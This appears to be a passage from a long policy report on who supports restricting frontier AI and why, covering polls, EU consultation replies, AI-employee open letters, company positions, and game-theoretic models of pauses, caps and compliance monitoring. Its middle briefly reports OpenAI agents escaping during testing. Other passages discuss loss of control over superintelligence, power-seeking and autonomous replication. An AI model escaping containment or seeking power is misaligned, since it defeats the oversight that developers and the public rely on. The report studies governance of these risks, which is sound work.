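Researchers may be less keen on restrictions because they know more about AI, but the difference doesn't seem to come from their forecasts. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 50% likely, the median answer was 2050 among both researchers and the public. If researchers had thought such systems were a century away, they would have seen little need to discourage them now.

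Fewer researchers (46%) than members of the public (59%) agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.47 points on this question and by 0.83 points on discouraging development. Differences in perceived danger could explain the whole 0.83-point gap only if each point of perceived danger changed support for discouragement by almost two points.

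Researchers also differed from the public in a belief that should have made them more willing to restrict AI with subjective experience. Only 33% of researchers thought AI would need subjective experience to be as fair a judge as a skilled human, compared with 61% of the public. People who think AI can do useful work without feeling anything give up less by discouraging AI that feels. Deciding whether to restrict these systems also requires expertise on consciousness and on whether a ban would work, which researchers don't necessarily gain from training language models.

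Professional interest is a second possible explanation. Restrictions could deprive researchers of grants, jobs or the chance to work on a favourite problem, and people tend to see the best in their own field. If professional interest determined people's views, employees of AI companies should have been the least enthusiastic about the 50 practices in the 2023 survey, because their employers would have to follow them. Instead, they were the most enthusiastic, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

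That result doesn't rule out self-interest. Schuett and colleagues took some of the practices from what companies already did or planned to do, so employees could endorse them without calling for much change at their companies. They also chose respondents for their knowledge of safety and governance, so the company employees among them were probably not typical engineers. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the test pooled every rating, so a single enthusiastic employee could count up to 50 times. When they compared the groups on each practice separately, they found no significant differences.

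Interests can also favour regulation. A rule that requires outside audits creates work for auditors and for academics who design tests. A large company may welcome an expensive rule that its smaller rivals can't afford, and some experts in the systemic-risk survey warned that requiring risk assessments before training could favour large companies in this way. Professional interest would be a more convincing explanation for the researchers' views in the 2024 comparison if the 17% who worked in industry were much more opposed to discouragement than the 78% who worked in universities. However, people who favour fast development may also be more likely to join companies.

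The third explanation is that organisers decide who counts as an expert. Before their main survey, Uuk and colleagues tested a longer list of measures on 15 people at a conference held by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group. Those 15 people rated thresholds of intolerable risk the most effective measure. The main survey's broader panel of 76 also thought thresholds useful, but rated them below audits, risk assessments and incident reports. The first sample was very small, and the two lists and rating tasks differed, but safety researchers do seem more drawn than the broader panel to a measure that can stop development.

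The makeup of a survey's sample also depends on which invitees choose to answer. Based on the published percentages, about 52 of the 303 people whom Uuk and colleagues invited worked in industry, and only six of them (12%) completed the survey, compared with about 29% of invitees from non-profits. Three of the study's six authors, including the first, were at the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023. This may have discouraged some company employees from responding.

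The shortage of industry experts probably did not change the main result. Even for the risk where incident reporting had the least support, about 53 of 76 experts (70%) agreed that it would work. At most six of those 53 worked in industry, so at least 47 of the other 70 experts (67%) agreed. If industry experts had made up the intended 17% of the panel and all of them had rejected the measure, overall support would still have been about 56% (0.83 × 67%). Under the same assumptions, thresholds would have lost majority support for at least one risk, where their actual support was only 51%.

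The 2024 comparison has a different selection problem. Dreksler and colleagues emailed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues, and only 6% of those invited took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so people can't have joined because of a special interest in conscious machines. But 85% of the researchers were men and fewer than half lived in North America, while the public sample was entirely American and roughly matched the population by sex. Some of the gap between researchers and the public may therefore reflect differences in sex or country.

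Governance specialists appear much more favourable to regulation than technical researchers, most likely because of selection. People who distrust self-regulation are more likely to study regulation professionally, and survey organisers then invite them because of that work. Their support for audits may be well informed, but it is poor evidence of what the people who build AI would accept.

### Researchers who want to slow down

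Technical researchers may also have become more cautious since 2024. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, equal numbers preferred slower and faster AI development, but in the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The AI break-ins of 2026 and companies' growing use of AI to do AI research are plausible reasons for such a change.

But the later survey was about frontier development and the earlier one about AI in general. A researcher who wants faster progress on AI for drug discovery and slower progress on the most powerful general-purpose models could have chosen "faster" in 2024 and "slow down" in 2026 without changing her mind. The newer result also doesn't show which policy researchers would choose. Some may want the conditional pause that most specialists endorsed in 2023, while others may want a limit on compute that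 applies even when no test has found a problem.

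## What companies, civil society groups and AI employees ask for

Companies and campaign groups don't take part in opinion polls, so researchers infer their preferences from what they send to governments or publish. In consultation replies, organisations rate a government's proposals, often adding pages of argument. An open letter is a single text with a list of signatories.

In both cases the participants select themselves. Suppose 1,000 organisations have a view on a testing rule and half of them support it. If 40% of the supporters reply to a consultation but only 20% of the opponents do, the government receives 200 replies in favour and 100 against, so two-thirds of the replies support a rule that only half of the organisations want. More replies wouldn't fix this, and weighting can't either, because nobody has a list of all the organisations with a stake in AI.

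Open letters are even harder to turn into percentages, because the people who don't sign include those who disagree, those who never saw the letter and those who worry about their jobs. Consultations also count organisations rather than people, so a trade association with hundreds of members counts the same as a charity with three staff. Percentages from either source therefore can't be compared with figures such as the 65% of voters who chose required review of AI models. Comparing groups that answered the same consultation questions is more informative.

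### Replies to the European Commission

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) makes such a comparison. It uses contributions to the European Commission's consultation, held between February and June 2020, on a white paper that preceded the AI Act. Of the 1,216 contributions, the study excludes 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. About 40% of the remaining 505 came from companies and business associations.

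Respondents to the Commission's questionnaire rated the importance of concerns and rules from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Six questions were about concerns, such as AI endangering safety, breaching fundamental rights or discriminating. Another six were about mandatory requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy, human oversight, information about a system's purpose, and clear rules on liability and safety. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six and used regression to estimate the average for each type of organisation.

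| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group supported some regulation, but business wanted looser rules than the other groups. The written comments show the same difference. Digital Europe, which represents the digital industry, asked the Commission to avoid burdensome requirements, while an NGO for undocumented migrants wanted outside evaluators instead of self-regulation.

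The scores probably understate the disagreement. A company may rate clear liability rules as very important because it wants to know what it would be liable for, even if it hopes the rules will be lenient. NGOs averaged 4.72 out of 5, so they could hardly have scored higher to show that they wanted something much stricter.

The gap between business and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which Tallberg and colleagues measured with an index of start-ups, investment and other business activity. The predicted business score for mandatory requirements was about 4.4 at the bottom of the index and about 4.1 at the top. The researchers had expected a wider gap in countries with stronger AI sectors because they thought businesses there had more to gain from a common European market and other groups there had seen more of AI's harms. The businesses in these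 countries may also include more AI developers, which would have to follow the rules. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the governments with the most frontier AI companies will receive the most divided advice.

The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release and covered AI in general. None of the 12 questions concerned a pause or a limit on compute, so although the study shows how these groups differ, it doesn't show whether any of them would support restricting frontier AI.

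### Ten priorities, ranked by 44 organisations

A more recent exercise did include a prohibition. For *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) asked civil society organisations which measures governments should adopt most urgently. The list began with a consultation of more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The organisers presented the results at a side event on 11 February 2025, where 61 participants identified gaps in AI governance and proposed ways to fill them. The organisers condensed those proposals into 15 priorities, then merged them into ten to make voting easier. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 organisations, including think tanks and research institutes, ranked the ten.

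| Place | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems | 7.25 |
| 2 | Mandatory independent audits of general-purpose AI, and checks on safety commitments with penalties | 6.52 |
| 3 | Crisis management and rapid response to urgent AI risks | 5.98 |
| 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including groups from the Global South | 4.73 |
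| 6 | Support for the global network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| 8 | Investment in "AI for Good" projects, such as in health and climate | 3.77 |
| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections in AI governance | 3.57 |
| 10 | Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

An organisation's first choice earned 10 points, its second 9, and so on. A measure's score is the average number of points it earned across all 44 organisations. If every organisation had ranked all ten measures, the scores would add up to 55. They add up to 48.8, so some organisations must have left measures out.

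Jeanmaire and colleagues interpret a higher average score as a stronger consensus, but an average doesn't show how much organisations agreed. A measure that 70% of them ranked first and 30% ranked last would score 7.3, slightly more than the red lines did. The spread of the rankings would show the level of agreement, but the published results give only averages.

The red lines also combine several policies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in the report, wants them to cover unacceptable uses by people and unacceptable behaviour by AI systems, and would require developers to show with high confidence that their systems will never behave in those ways. Jeanmaire and colleagues suggest that earlier proposals to prohibit autonomous replication, power-seeking and help with weapons of mass destruction contributed to the result. An organisation could have ranked red lines first to outlaw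 certain police uses of AI or to stop anyone building superintelligence.

The list did not include a pause or a compute cap. Support for the safety institutes, the closest item to public funding of safety research, ranked sixth, well below the binding measures. This suggests that these organisations considered binding rules more urgent than additional research, though the survey reached them through civil society networks, whose members may be unusually keen on regulation.

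### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI company employees made a more cautious request on 28 July in their open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

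An early copy of the letter listed 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

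The frontier lab employees' open letter asks for the means to slow AI development later, not for a slowdown now. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, nonetheless reported for CNN that the signatories had urged the government to slow development. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can still want the means to carry one out. The blogger thezvi, who would have gone further than the letter, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this distinction let people sign before they thought there was enough evidence to act.

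The signatories' comments show that they disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The number of signatories is therefore much stronger evidence of support for preparing to slow down than of support for slowing down.

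OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea as companies. OpenAI said AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow" development. Meta declined to comment to CNN, although its chief AI scientist had signed.

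The letter says the employees turned to the government because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. If the comparison is right, a company can keep racing and still sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, so its refusal to slow down alone is poor evidence of what it would accept if the same rule bound its rivals.

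### The companies' positions in September 2026

By September, Amodei wanted AI capabilities to improve more slowly, starting immediately, as he wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI had just asked Congress for binding rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

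| | Main request or position | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common standards and limits among companies in democracies, then global coordination | Slow capability gains without halting training |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports | No fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe |
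| Zuckerberg, for Meta | A company can delay its own model | No need for an industry-wide slowdown |

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He argued that current models provide much more evidence, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The limits on the rate of progress would depend on other companies and, for some forms of coordination, on government support.

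OpenAI's request was closer to the mandatory standards that voters prefer in polls. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the request included evaluations a model would have to pass before deployment. The company also wanted to define conditions that would justify slowing or stopping development of systems that developers can't adequately secure, according to the Spanish-language news report *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (Diario TI, 2026). This resembles the conditional pause that specialists endorsed in 2023. Its effect would depend greatly on who decided whether the conditions had been met.

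Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a much weaker policy because, although it might protect the public from misuse, it would do little about a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

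None of the three companies asked for a general halt. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* that the policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in a memo that a data-centre moratorium could become the 2028 election's equivalent of the 2002 vote for the Iraq war.

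### Would the rules burden rivals?

Critics close to the White House argue that the leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Nemitz (2026, *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*) asks whether OpenAI's audit proposals would create a "regulatory moat" by setting requirements that only rich companies could meet.

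OpenAI replies that the rules should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and shouldn't restrict open models. This answers the complaint about start-ups well, because they would face no new costs, but it is less convincing for a challenger about to reach the frontier, whose costs would begin just as it started to compete with the leaders.

OpenAI's record looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation than to use it against rivals. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A company that wanted audits as a moat against rivals should have welcomed the bill. Nemitz accuses OpenAI of both fighting oversight and seeking a moat, but both can be true only if the company favours rules it can shape and resists the others. Salvaggio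 (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, mentions a more sympathetic explanation, that OpenAI objected to a state making the rules or to the bill's details.

OpenAI's spending and statements don't quite match either. In September it promised to support state laws until Congress acted, but its president was helping to fund a political committee that wanted federal law to override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. His donations aren't company policy, but they are a reason not to conclude that OpenAI has changed its mind until it backs a specific federal bill.

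OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills that month is weak evidence of such a change, because most of them would require little of the company. Newsom signed two of them on the day OpenAI announced its support. One creates a way to designate independent evaluators without requiring developers to hire them, and the other regulates the auditors. The third bill covers companies that make synthetic DNA. Only the fourth, on chatbots and children, would clearly put new duties on a company like OpenAI.

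Amodei's plan fits the suspicion better in one respect, because it would limit the rate of progress, which can preserve a leader's advantage. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading company's AI scores 100 on some scale of capability, a rival's scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year. If a rule limits everyone to 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead while the rule lasts. If the rule instead forbids anything above 110, the rival catches up in a year and a half. Leaders can agree to a limit on speed more easily, but everyone else has a reason to be suspicious of it. Anthropic's response to a fixed ceiling would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a limit on speed.

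Amodei openly wants to hold back Chinese rivals by keeping advanced chips from them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Some evidence weighs against the suspicion that leading AI companies support regulation to hold back competitors. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators at first burdened only Anthropic, although it may also have reassured investors. In the European consultation, technology companies rated mandatory requirements no higher than other businesses did (4.06 and 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance). They should have rated them higher if they had generally seen regulation as a way to hold back competitors. However, only about 52 of the replies came from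 technology companies, and the consultation took place in 2020, while the suspicion is about the few companies that lead now.

A rule can reduce risk even if it benefits the company that supports it, so legislators needn't reject audits just because OpenAI might profit from them. But they have reason to be careful about relying on the company's advice on where to set the capability threshold or its estimates of what an audit would cost.

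## Who bears the cost of restrictions, and who is left exposed

Critics who accuse the leading AI companies of wanting rules that hurt smaller rivals are objecting on grounds of distributive fairness, which is how justly a policy divides its burdens and benefits. Procedural fairness is how justly a government decides on a policy and enforces it. A policy can be fair in one way and unfair in the other. For example, a legislature might hold open hearings and then vote for a cap that ruins one company.

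| Instrument | Who bears most of the direct cost | Main question about procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding of safety research | Taxpayers | Who chooses the projects? |
| Voluntary commitments | Developers that keep their promises | Can anyone outside the company check? |
| Mandatory standards | Developers that the law covers | Who writes the tests, and can a developer appeal? |
| Quantitative cap | Developers above the limit | Who can change the limit? |
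| Pause | Developers about to train a model, and people waiting for its benefits | Who decides when it ends? |
| Superintelligence prohibition | Anyone who would have gained from superintelligence | Who decides what counts as superintelligence? |

Voluntary commitments put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage, because a rival can break the same promise and release its model first. Mandatory standards remove the rival's advantage but can burden small developers more. A $5 million audit, for example, would add 0.1% to a $5 billion training budget but 10% to a $50 million one.

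Whoever makes these decisions will start with little public trust. Labow reports that 39% of Americans in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Similarly, CBS News found that people tended not to expect companies to manage AI responsibly on their own.

### Three developers, two ways to reach the same total

Suppose three developers use 10, 4 and 1 units of compute. A government could freeze them at those levels, cap each at 4 units, or make each cut its use by 40%.

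| Rule | Leader | Second developer | Third developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Uniform cap of 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 40% cut for everyone | 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 9 |

The uniform cap sets the same maximum for every developer, and only the leader has to cut back. That seems fair if the largest developer creates most of the risk and is best able to hold back. The 40% cut reduces every developer by the same proportion and preserves the ranking. But the third developer may have needed its whole unit to stay in business, while the leader can probably manage with 6.

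A freeze lets each developer keep what it already has, which environmental economists call grandfathering. Nobody loses anything immediately, but the third developer can never catch up, however good its ideas or its safety record. The freeze also leaves the total at 15, so it prevents growth but doesn't reduce current activity.

The cap and the cut reach the same total, but they may not reduce risk equally. If the danger comes mainly from the largest training run, the cap reduces it more, because the leader can use only 4 units instead of 6. If it comes from the total amount of development, the cap may weaken over time, because the third developer could grow from 1 unit to 4, raising the total to 12, and new developers could enter.

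The choice between the cap and the cut also matters more if the developers are in rival countries. If the leader is American and the second developer is Chinese, the cap eliminates an American advantage of 2.5 to 1, while the cut preserves it. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence resembles the cap because it would set uniform ceilings.

### Does fairness affect support?

Research on climate policy suggests that voters may care about these differences. *Meta-analyses of fifteen determinants of public opinion about climate change taxes and laws* (Bergquist et al., 2022) found that perceived fairness was among the strongest predictors of support.

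The finding doesn't show that making a policy fairer would increase support by the same amount. People who already like a carbon tax may call it fair for that reason. Fairness may also matter more for climate taxes, which voters personally pay, than for AI restrictions.

No published survey seems to have compared how fair people find a particular restriction on frontier AI with how much they support it. Lundgren and Tallberg measured perceived risk, trust in technology firms and several other possible influences on support for AI regulation, but those don't show whether people think a rule divides its burden fairly. Researchers could show one random group the uniform cap and another the 40% cut, then ask both groups whether the rule is fair and whether they support it. They could also vary whether the leading developer is American or Chinese, to separate concern for fairness from concern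 for national advantage.

### People exposed to AI, and people exposed to limits on it

Some people are especially vulnerable to AI, to restrictions on it, or to both. A worker may lose a job to an AI system, and a patient may die waiting for a treatment that a more capable system would have helped to find.

A restriction on frontier AI also may not protect the people who worry most about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. The 2025 draft agreement could allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, so he might lose his job even if the agreement stopped superintelligence.

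In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Support for the top two goals was similar in both parties. Republicans gave more importance to competing with other countries, and Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm.

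Respondents could call every goal very important, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up. Protecting workers could also mean many things, including retraining, unemployment benefits, a tax on automation or a pause in AI development, so we can't assume that all of the eight in ten who want workers protected also support restricting development.

Concern about inequality divides the parties more than concern about jobs does. In the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 54% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would increase economic inequality, including 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Politicians will probably win support from both parties more easily if they defend a restriction as protection for workers rather than as a way to reduce inequality.

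People who expect AI to widen the income gap don't necessarily expect to lose from it themselves. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll, 49% of voters earning at least $50,000 expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 37% of those earning less. Yet Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports that four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. If those expectations are right, better-paid workers have more to lose from a restriction that delays useful systems. Neither poll included a question about who would bear the cost of restricting AI.

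### The argument that restraint leaves a country exposed

Strategic vulnerability is the exposure of a country or company that restricts itself while its rivals do not. The argument against a country restricting itself alone depends on four claims:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a large advantage over the others.
2. If one country restricts its developers, its rivals will continue.
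3. The rivals will overtake it before it can respond.
4. Falling behind would be worse for the country than the danger that the restriction avoids.

If all four claims are true, a country shouldn't restrict itself alone. It doesn't follow that the country should refuse a restriction that also binds its rivals, because the second claim would then be false unless the rivals cheated. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a possible agreement to limit AI development. That distrust could stop an American government from signing an agreement, even though it isn't evidence of how China would behave.

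*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how quickly a rival would overtake a country that stopped AI development. In its example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from discoveries that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore stop for a while without losing its place, but not indefinitely.

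Finke estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, but few Americans think their country is ahead. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of adults think China is more advanced in AI, 12% think the United States is, and the rest see the two as about equal or aren't sure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead would see a pause as giving up the chance to catch up, rather than losing part of a lead.

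### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

The fourth claim, that falling behind would be worse than the danger avoided, depends on how bad losing control of superintelligence would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which two countries each choose to race or pause. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*.

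A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has none. But racing also makes winning more likely. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence is fairly low, racing against an equal rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. Racing against a paused rival gives an expected payoff of

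0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

This falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the rival races is better than racing only if *C* exceeds about 8.9, because the country that pauses would probably lose and still face the danger from its rival's system.

The table applies the same formulas to other cases. Each figure is the lowest value of *C* at which pausing is in the country's interest.

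| Case | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning if both choose alike | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Follower with a 20% chance of winning if both choose alike | 3.1 | 14.8 |

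For equal rivals in the first row, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes whenever *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. Each country does what it expects the other to do. Both would do better by pausing, so the obstacle is mistrust, and inspections could help. Below 1.6, a country would race even if it trusted its rival's promise to pause. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore only one of the situations that rival governments might face.

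The last two rows show how strategic vulnerability relates to fairness. A mutual pause preserves the leader's 80% chance of eventually winning, so the leader has little reason to break it, while the follower has much more reason to gamble. It is therefore hardest to get the follower to agree to a freeze at present levels, and perceived unfairness is only part of the reason. A rule that made the two more equal would lower the follower's threshold from 3.1 to 1.6 but raise the leader's from almost nothing to 1.6.

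These thresholds depend on favourable assumptions about pausing. In the model, a pause eliminates the risk of losing control, and one of the countries still builds safe superintelligence afterwards. Under a permanent prohibition, neither country would gain the benefits of superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has only one round and two countries, each treated as a single rational actor. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

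The model also can't show that governments will pause, because that depends on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern has grown since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". A leader who sincerely believes that will see little reason to pause, even if the true value of *C* is enormous.

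### Why an agreement may become harder to keep

Gan's model also covers secret cheating. Both countries continue to acquire computing power during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can reach the frozen frontier. In the model's example, compute doubles every six months, and the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating.

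After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Growing compute shortens the time available, so limiting chips as well as training should help an agreement last.

Cheating is harder to deter when the leader and follower have more equal compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it started just as far behind, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A uniform cap might therefore make an agreement more attractive to the follower but harder to police.

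Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the exact dates matter less than the fact that the danger from restraint can change over time. A country might pause safely for a year and then become vulnerable in the third year.

### What Americans say when the question mentions China

Most Americans in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but more wanted companies to slow down than to keep the current pace. These views are compatible if people think the country can slow down and stay ahead, or if they want both countries to slow down. In Pew's survey, 43% of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important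 (54% to 34%).

In several polls, people had to choose between caution and competition. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a 2024 poll from the AI Policy Institute, The Straits Times reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, and Napolitan News published another in March 2026.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Competitive answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80–20 |
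| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure that AI is safe and responsible | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73–23 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50–23 |
| Napolitan News, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43–33 |

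Caution was the more popular choice in every poll, but its margin was only 10 points in the Napolitan question, where the wording included the possibility that strict regulation might let China take the lead. The Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos questions let respondents choose careful development without accepting that the country would fall behind. The smaller margin probably reflects this difference, although the Napolitan question was also about risks rather than priorities.

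Majority support for caution doesn't always disappear when people are told about its downsides. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when these could mean giving up the lead to China. The polling firm Change Research conducted the survey in April 2026. A majority in its survey a year earlier also wanted to maintain America's lead, so voters can want the lead and still be willing to risk it for safety.

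In a poll, the America's New Majority Project asked people the same question about AI development twice. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this a "14% increase", which probably means a rise of 14 percentage points from 19%. Mentioning the threat seems to have changed some minds, but two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest development. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the threat and how much from hearing the question again.

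No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether China would accept the same restriction. The closest is the conjoint experiment by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in which broad participation mattered most to respondents. But an agreement among many countries might still leave out the rival that worries voters.

Researchers could directly test why people oppose a pause by describing the same one to three randomly assigned groups. The first would read that only the United States would stop, the second that China had also agreed, and the third that China had agreed and inspectors could check its compliance. If support were much higher in the second group than in the first, many opponents would be worried about restricting their country alone rather than about the pause itself. If it were higher only in the third, distrust of China would explain much of the opposition.

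### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier AI company to restrict, but a catastrophe could still harm their citizens, and a freeze could keep these countries from ever building their own industry. They may also have little say in the terms of a restriction. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, who would then press other states to join. Those states might benefit from the agreement and still object that others had written the rules.

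In Pew's survey, which asked only Americans, 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% expected it to narrow the gap. A restriction could narrow that gap by slowing the leading countries, or preserve it by preventing others from catching up.

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment is the best evidence available from poorer countries. American and Chinese respondents were less keen on international rules than the others, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that they are protecting their countries' competitive positions. People elsewhere have less of a lead to lose and may see international rules as their only chance to influence frontier AI. But with only seven countries, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

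People in poorer countries also don't necessarily prefer government control. Lundgren and Tallberg connect Brazilians' and South Africans' openness to private rules to research showing that people look to non-state bodies when their governments are poorly equipped to regulate complex technology. People in these two countries might therefore have less confidence than Germans in a treaty that relied on each government to inspect its own developers.

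None of the seven countries is among the world's poorest, and the experiment didn't cover how to divide the costs of a restriction fairly. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI development are sparse in most countries. Negotiators therefore have little evidence for claiming that the world wants a pause or that poor countries would never accept one.

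## How preferences should count in choosing an instrument

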